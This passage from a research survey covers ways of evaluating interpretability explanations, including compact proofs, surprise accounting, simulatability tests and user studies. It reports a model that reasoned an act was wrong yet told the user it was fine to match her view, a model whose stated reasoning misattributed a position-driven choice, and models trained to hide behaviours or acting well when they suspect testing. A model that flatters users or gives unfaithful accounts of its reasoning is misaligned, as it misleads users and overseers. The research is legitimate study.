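| Cubic | The model has separate paths, and the order of the numbers matters little | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on the size of each number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the approximation better, so tightness is also some indication of faithfulness. The evidence for this is modest, since even the clearest trend explained only 41% of the variation.

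These proofs avoid two problems with circuit scores. Researchers don't have to choose between zeros, averages and resampled values, because the proof assumes that every unexplained part does whatever would hurt accuracy most. The bound also covers every input in the stated distribution, not just a sample. But it only bounds accuracy, so an explanation that covered none of the model's mistakes could still guarantee close to 99.92%.

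*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a follow-up on networks trained to perform group operations, a family of algebraic tasks. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. Two research teams had proposed incompatible mechanisms for this task, so proofs may help researchers choose between rival accounts.

### Why small errors add up

A proof has to allow for the worst combination of everything it leaves unexplained. Suppose one part of a model lowers the right answer's score by 10 on some inputs, and another part raises it by 10 on the same inputs. Their combined effect is always 0, but a proof that treats them separately must allow for −10. Gross and colleagues tightened their bounds by grouping terms that vary together. Without this grouping, the sub-cubic bound was 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

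Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* bounds them with a rule of this form:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between inputs. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bounds on the accumulated error after each of five layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1. The real errors may mostly cancel, but the bound must also hold if they don't.

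Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a model with one layer. Several matrices multiplied together determine how much attention each number gets, and a simple approximation of the product was very accurate. When they approximated each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying out the matrices would have fixed this, but the explanation was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

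Writing each proof by hand is another obstacle to scaling. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for several layers) into a proof. The bound is informative for a single block of neurons, but the errors for a whole model are so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Some of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron. In one layer of a small language model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance when training penalized these interactions, compared with 10% without the penalty.

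*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far a sparse autoencoder can depart from the model at a given layer, over a region of activity that includes small rewordings of a sentence. In GPT-2, the gap was larger in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to tighten the limit reduced it by about 90% and reduced the number of active features by 81%, so a simpler explanation isn't always less accurate. Their software can't yet follow a region of inputs through a whole language model, so they construct the region again at each layer.

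### Counting surprise

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proofs are too strict to work for large networks, because they have to rule out every accidental interaction. ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, so their conclusions can change if somebody finds more. For example, a person can treat the digits of π as random and estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC's heuristic explanation of the model that finds the largest of four numbers approximates the errors rather than assuming the worst case, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds.

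ARC scores such explanations by surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term measures how many things in the explanation worked out by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know the explanation.

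ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| What the explanation notices | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also a pattern in the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
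| Also a pattern in the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR gate reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits. The pattern in the NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and reduces the surprise by barely more than that. The last pattern is that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half. This completes the explanation, because one of the two halves is always TRUE.

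The method measures both the length of an explanation and its poor fit in bits, but the number of bits depends on what the researcher assumes beforehand. Specifying that the gate is an OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR were assumed to be equally likely. With four equally likely types of gate, it would take 2 bits.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) also uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. By this standard, ARC fully explained a network with 10 weights that finds the larger and smaller of two numbers. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimisation needed. ARC "more-or-less" explained a network with 32 weights.

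Researchers could not fully explain a network with 432 weights that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out that some of its neurons track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their design.

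### Estimating behaviour without running the model

A more practical test is whether an explanation lets researchers estimate a model's average behaviour with less computation than running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an alarm that goes off only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can multiply the three probabilities to get the alarm's probability, 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas waiting for the alarm to go off would take about 10¹⁸.

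Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved something similar for simple layered networks with random weights. Their algorithm never runs the network. It starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates the approximate averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer's activity from those of the layer before. For a network n neurons wide and a typical error of ε, the running times grow as follows:

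sampling: n² / ε²

their algorithm: n / ε²

They proved this for networks of fixed depth with a certain class of activation functions, when ε is no larger than about 1/n. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

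Random networks haven't learned anything, so this result doesn't explain any learned behaviour. The algorithm does help with the unexplained remainder that ruined the proofs, because it estimates how noise combines instead of assuming the worst case. To handle trained networks, it would need information about what they have learned. One of ARC's ideas is to compress the weights by finding a more structured random process that would typically produce weights like them.

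### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from four philosophical accounts. They take accuracy and precision (making narrow predictions) from the Bayesian account, and consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness (success on new data) from Thomas Kuhn's. David Deutsch's account adds that an explanation should be hard to vary, and the nomological account adds that it should appeal to general laws.

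An explanation is hard to vary, on their definition, if no small edit would raise

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If both terms are in bits, this is much like ARC's total surprise with the sign reversed. An exception added to rescue a failing explanation must therefore improve the fit by more bits than it costs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four methods by these virtues. Clustering similar inputs gives a simpler description of a model's behaviour but doesn't identify causes. Sparse autoencoders are designed for accuracy and simplicity, but some of their features hardly affect the model's output. Circuits provide causal explanations that researchers can test, but each circuit usually covers only one task. Compact proofs do best because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly. The comparison is a little uneven,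 since researchers use compact proofs to evaluate explanations found by other methods.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods neglect simplicity, general laws, unification and co-explanation. Co-explanation is how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than one at a time. Suppose an explanation implies that two attention heads are always active together, on half of all inputs. The probability that both are active is 1/2, while multiplying their separate probabilities gives 1/4. When both are active, the co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. Unification is the average co-explanation over the data that might have been observed. Both measures favour mechanisms that a model reuses. If the same heads help with many tasks, describing them once can shorten the whole collection of explanations, even if no single circuit gets simpler.

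### Behaviour with no short explanation

Some behaviour may not have a short explanation. If a model has memorised the capitals of countries, no rule leads from "France" to "Paris". ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation when no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A person could still understand that the model looks up the answer, and know which countries the table includes.

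Other behaviour is only partly compressible. *Competing with sampling* describes a program with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten. It outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those bits. A good explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, which reduces 2¹⁰⁰ cases to 1,024. The 49% is due to chance, so the only way to find it is to calculate it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* relates this to sophistication, a measure that counts only the structured part of an object's description. A random string can't be shortened, but "it's random" covers everything important about it. Understanding such behaviour would mean describing its structure and recognising that the rest is noise.

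There may also be a short explanation that nobody can find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so well that no efficient study of its code reveals more than running it would. If a network's weights were disguised like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training. ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena themselves.

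A good explanation in ARC's sense might be as large and unreadable as the network, because ARC intends it for an algorithm to use. People could use the algorithm to estimate how often the model fails, even when failures are too rare to find by sampling. By de Regt's standard, they still wouldn't understand the model, because the explanation would not be intelligible to them.

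## Whether the explanation predicts new behaviour

An explanation that people can read may still be no help in working out what the model will do next. To find out, researchers ask an observer, either a person or another model, to predict the model's output on a changed version of the input. Counterfactual simulatability is how much the explanation improves these predictions:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

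If an observer predicts 70 of 100 outputs correctly without the explanation and 78 with it, the gain in accuracy is 8 percentage points. Researchers can score each prediction by comparing it with the model's actual output, so they don't have to ablate anything or decide what the model relied on.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to use this test on free-text explanations written by language models, though they credit the idea to earlier work. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. That explanation is reasonable about Casablanca, and a reader would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

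For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write several follow-up questions, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is the share of these predictions that matched the model's real answers. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect bad explanations. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated with its precision (0.01). Training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

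Chen and colleagues always showed observers the explanation, so the 80% doesn't measure how much the explanation helped. Someone who assumed that GPT-4 usually answers correctly might have done nearly as well without it.

### Leaked answers and strong observers

If researchers test an observer on the same input that the explanation is about, the explanation can leak the output. An observer who reads "so the answer is yes" will predict the output perfectly without learning anything about the model. Changing the input prevents this leak, but the explanation may still contain facts that help the observer solve the new question, and anyone who knows the right answer can usually predict what a capable model will say.

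Hong and Roth (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages and asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three small models would answer the second question, with and without an explanation of the model's answer to the first. The small models wrote some of the explanations themselves. The others were attributions, which Hong and Roth turned into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

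| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reasons given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top attribution, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning appears to be by far the best explanation for prediction, but most of its benefit came from information about the passage, which would help with predicting any model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 from those models' own reasoning. In one successful case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already stated that the passage doesn't mention such an office,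 so GPT-5-mini only had to repeat that conclusion.

Researchers can check for this kind of leak by swapping in another model's explanation, as Hong and Roth did. Only the additional gain from a model's own explanation is evidence that the explanation is about that model.

A strong observer may also not need an explanation. An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared two language models as observers on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for the weaker observer and 15 for the stronger one. On follow-up questions that included some supporting facts, the stronger observer was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, and the weaker one 40.5%.

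These gains may be partly an artefact of how accuracy is scored. Hong and Roth report how often the observers guessed separately from how often those guesses were right, because observers could decline to predict. If overall accuracy counts a refusal as a failure, an explanation can raise the score just by making observers more willing to guess.

The 28 people in the same study benefited much less. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. One participant correctly predicted whether the model would call police work dangerous, then changed the prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The evidence that explanations made people more confident is stronger than the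 evidence for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people predict the model.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts

If simulatability is a good test, researchers can also train models to do well on it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. An observer model read the answering model's reasoning and predicted what that model would have answered without the cue. Hase and Potts trained the answering models on reasoning that led to correct predictions, much of which the models produced by rewriting their own misleading reasoning.

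In one example, a user described eating her husband's doughnut and said she thought this was fine. After training, the model reasoned that eating it was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered that it was fine. An observer can tell from this reasoning that the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. The training made the model write that it was deferring to the user, but did nothing to discourage it from deferring.

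Hase and Potts score the observer by

√( share of real influences detected × share of unaffected answers correctly cleared )

so an observer cannot do well by always blaming the cue. On one dataset, the share of real influences detected rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. If false alarms were 3% throughout, the score would have risen from 34% to 92%.

The results were much weaker when the changes were more varied. A language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts kept only those on which the observer and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the observer could not succeed just by solving the question. The observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, accuracy also rose for an observer who saw the model's original answer but not its reasoning, so the improvement there came from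 more consistent answers.

Training on planted cues didn't generalise to the varied questions. It also barely helped with cues against an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. Planted cues make prediction unusually easy because there is one obvious possible influence on the answer, and the only question is whether it had an effect.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

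Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE to test explanations of behaviour whose causes nobody planted. It works in four steps:

1. The target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
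3. An agent tests possible causes by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. The target responds 30 times to each edited prompt, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 runs. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat 10 as the maximum.

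CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that an edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers leave out anything in between, because rates measured over 30 runs are imprecise. These are some of the edits to the randomNum prompt:

| Edit | Error rate afterwards | Change from 87% (points) | Claim |
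|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | 43 | Left out |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% | 13 | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | 7 | False |

The false claims are hard to dismiss without running the experiment, because the agent had found each of them promising enough to test.

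### Three tools and no gain

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether interpretability tools would help an observer judge the claims. Each observer read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some observers could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were activation oracles, which answer questions about activations; natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English; and sparse autoencoders with named features.

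The score, called AUROC, is the probability that an observer rates a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. These are the results on 1,294 claims:

| Observer | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
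| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any observer, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result for Opus with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. They also varied the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but neither helped. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

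The tools did influence the observers' verdicts. The natural language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case the descriptions helped the observer. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot must respond in natural language. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that generate text from models that don't, so the observer correctly became more doubtful of the claim.

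In another case the descriptions misled the observer. A user asked about Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

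The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of causation appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to what the observer had worked out from the conversation improved its score by only 0.001. Even an accurate description may add nothing if the observer has already learned the same thing from the conversation.

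The descriptions mostly provide evidence of association, while the claims are about interventions. To get from one to the other, an observer has to use general knowledge of language models, which a frontier model already has.

### How far the negative result reaches

All three tools only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let observers edit the prompt, because that would reveal the answer, or alter the model's activity, because that would nearly reveal it. They therefore didn't test causal methods such as ablation and interchange interventions. They also don't know how well a tool that read activations perfectly could do, since some claims may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

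The main results cover selected cases. For Gemma, the researchers started with 4,433 claims and kept those with a concrete mechanism, a reproducible effect and an edit that changed only one thing. This selection doesn't explain the null result, because the tools gave no gain on the full set either. A more important limit is that every true claim is about something in the prompt that an edit can change. Tools may be more useful when no edit can isolate the cause, such as when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested but never says so.

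The same kinds of tools had succeeded in auditing games, in which an agent looks for a behaviour that researchers have trained a model to hide. In those games, a tool can reveal a concept that isn't in the prompt, and the agent can flag it as suspicious. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the conversation, along with many other features that look equally relevant.

Defenders of these tools often value them for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues also question this benefit. They took four causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with natural language autoencoders, including the plan for a rhyme. They then asked older Claude models to guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. For every cause, the right answer was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest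 that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them.

The observers were also all frontier models. A less capable observer might have gained something from the tools, since explanations helped Hong and Roth's weaker observer about twice as much as the stronger one.

### Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

CHIVE changes one prompt at a time. It is harder to predict how a model will behave on a different kind of input by studying it on familiar ones. Lee and colleagues call detecting failures on such inputs a significant challenge for current methods, but two studies have had some success.

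Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, every string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get everything right by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules disagree on a string such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but on strings where the rules disagree, some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule.

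The researchers looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished violations of the nesting rule, meaning positions where closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones so far. Models with at least one such head usually followed the rule on new strings. The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models whose heads consistently attended to the violations got worse at following the rule. But models with a more common type of head, which changed its target depending on how the string ended, got better at it. The presence of these more common heads had predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though they made it worse at doing so.

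Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where a study can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without showing that one causes the other. Such a correlation is useful only if there are enough cases to establish it. Li and colleagues could check how hundreds of similar models behaved on new strings, but a developer with one large model has no such population.

The effects of ablation on familiar strings would have been a poor guide to its effects on new ones. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24).

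In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which answers from a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be wrong. For IOI, they used an algorithm with an internal variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. They took the variable's value from a new sentence and inserted it into sentences the model had already answered correctly. If the model then chose the name in the recorded position, they predicted that its answer to the new sentence was also right. They call this counterfactual simulation, but it is an interchange intervention in which no observer reads an explanation.

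When the names came from another language, the model's accuracy on IOI fell from 98% to 83%. The intervention distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with at most 0.767 for the model's confidence. It was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested across five tasks. On ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where the researchers knew only a small part of the mechanism, it did no better than the model's confidence.

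Li and colleagues found that a part of a model can help predict which rule the model has learned without helping to carry out that rule. Huang and colleagues found that the parts a model uses are the most reliable guide to its errors. The results are compatible because the two studies predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many models, and any consistent side effect of learning a rule can help identify the models that learned it. Huang and colleagues needed to predict whether one model's mechanism had worked on a particular input, which a side effect may not reveal.

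### Prediction without explanation

A system can also predict a model's behaviour well without explaining it. A copy of the model is the simplest example. Karvonen and colleagues trained another such system by giving Qwen3-8B about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, each with a yes-or-no answer. On new claims, its AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, which was given the same conversations.

Qwen's ability to do this seems to come from seeing many examples of how a model behaves, rather than from information about its own internal state. A Llama model, which has no access to Qwen's internal state, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well after the same training about Qwen. Qwen also did just as well as Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour.

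Training models to explain themselves in words worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers predict the target's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects and were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that Mayne and colleagues (2026) found self-explanations helpful when models classified tables of data, where the possible causes are easier to list.

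CHIVE also found misleading reasoning in a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering. The model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

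Li and colleagues defend prediction as a goal in its own right. They take an instrumentalist view of science, on which theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe what is really there. This is reasonable for someone who only needs a warning that a model will fail on a certain kind of input, because a reliable forecaster would be enough even if no one could explain why it works.

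Predicting new behaviour isn't enough for understanding in de Regt's sense, because the person has to make the prediction by using something intelligible. Someone who passes on a forecaster's answers has no more insight into the model than before. They also can't tell when the forecaster is about to fail, except from its past record.

In the randomNum case, anyone who knows that Gemma makes errors when the parameter names suggest a range can guess that "upper" and "lower" will also cause errors, and that neutral names will mostly prevent them. A forecaster could make the same predictions, but only if someone thought to ask about those names. The explanation leaves out how the names affect Gemma's internal computation, so it would not help a developer fix the problem by editing the network.

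## Whether people and auditing agents do better with the explanation

People might want to use an explanation for more than predicting a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests also testing whether explanations help people find the cause of an error or propose a fix. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls such tests usefulness evaluations and separates them from tests of faithfulness, because they measure how well someone does the task the explanation was meant for.

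An explanation can also make people more willing to rely on a model, or make them feel they understand it. These effects don't always come with better performance. In one of Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested heat maps from six attribution methods on 1,150 people. Participants first saw five images, each with the class the model had chosen, and most participants also saw a heat map for each image. They then predicted the model's choice on seven new images without heat maps, so a map could not give away the answer and they had only the rule they had learned from the earlier images. They went through this sequence three times.

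Each participant saw only one kind of map, or none. An earlier experiment had tested everyone first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have raised the second score. Colin and colleagues also included a control group whose maps marked the most eye-catching parts of each picture without using the model. If those maps had helped, the benefit would have come from paying closer attention.

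The measure of success was a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

A utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. In one task, people who trained with maps from the Grad-CAM method averaged 82.5% over the three tests, and people who trained without maps averaged 61.6%. The utility was 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34.

That task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. The model misclassified half of the images, so participants who only recognised the animals would have predicted its choices no better than chance. The second task used leaves from two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape, and participants had to work out which features the model used. In the third, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes. It often confused them, and had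 misclassified half of the images in the task.

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

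Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps on huskies and wolves. On leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better. No method helped with foxes. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves, so a method's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on another.

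Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is thin. People shown the control maps did slightly better on the leaves task than people shown no maps, and with about 30 people in each group, their slightly lower scores on the other two tasks could be due to chance.

### Why the maps did not help with foxes

Colin and colleagues tested whether the fox maps were less faithful than the maps for the other tasks. They removed the pixels that each map marked as most important, a few at a time, and recorded how quickly the model's score fell. By this measure, the fox maps were about as faithful as the others. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. Across methods, the relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative.

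This result is about one way to score faithfulness, and it depends on what replaces the removed pixels. The control maps had no connection to the model and never helped significantly, so the result doesn't show that an explanation can be useful without such a connection.

Complexity does not seem to explain the result for foxes, whose maps were not unusually complex. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity by how far a standard image format could compress it. On huskies and wolves, simpler maps were much more useful, which fits the argument that leaving things out can help people understand. The results for leaves were inconclusive.

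Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that heat maps show viewers where to look without showing them what to look for. If a map highlights the ground behind a husky, a viewer can easily see the snow. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to how pointed or how broad they are. The researchers used an automatic measure of visual similarity and found that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task. They also found that methods were generally less useful the more alike these regions looked.

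With only three tasks, this hypothesis is plausible but not established. Another possible cause is that the model's mistakes about foxes follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. But if the hypothesis is right, a more faithful heat map would not have helped, because heat maps don't contain the kind of information that was missing. Explanations that name concepts could in principle supply it. Colin and colleagues cite a test of this with synthetic images, into which the researchers had built a known bias. Neither concept-based explanations nor examples of changed images helped people identify the feature that caused the bias.

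### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11% of the conference papers they surveyed included a study with users, though they left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports, from a collection of more than 18,000 papers, that only 0.7% of explainability papers from the past decade had tested their methods with people. It also cites a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had done so. The percentage depends on which papers researchers count and what they accept as a test.

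People who use explanations at work don't test them much either. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. 26 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly, but 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it, and only four had run a user study. When choosing a method, more of them had considered how easy it was to use than whether rigorous research supported it. People who had found explanations helpful may have been more likely to answer the survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues also point out that practitioners are sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they have misread.

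Studies that test explanations of a network's internal parts with people are small and mostly concern software for exploring a model. In *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 computer science students evaluated a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder features. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave a similar tool to five PhD students who study interpretability. The model sorted news articles into four topics, and the autoencoder had 6,144 features, with eight active on each token. Since nobody could inspect all the features, the tool ranked them by how often the model made a chosen kind of error, such as labelling a science article as business, when each feature was active.

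The students spent 30 minutes exploring the model and generally found the rankings helpful. But the tool showed only a few words around the point where a feature was active, so they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. Some features had no clear meaning, and one student thought the quality of the autoencoder would limit the tool. Kerrigan and colleagues wanted feedback on the design, so they did not measure whether the features helped the students predict or correct the model's errors.

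Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, tested two techniques on people with no background in AI research. The logit lens takes the activity partway through a language model and shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Before building their tool, the researchers taught this technique to 13 graduate students in philosophy. One student interested in gender stereotypes wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions about the model in general from this result. Several participants wanted a way to test whether the model used what the lens revealed.

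PatchLens therefore adds interchange interventions, which let a user drag the activity at one word of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum and see the predicted city change from Rome to Paris. In the main experiment, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built.

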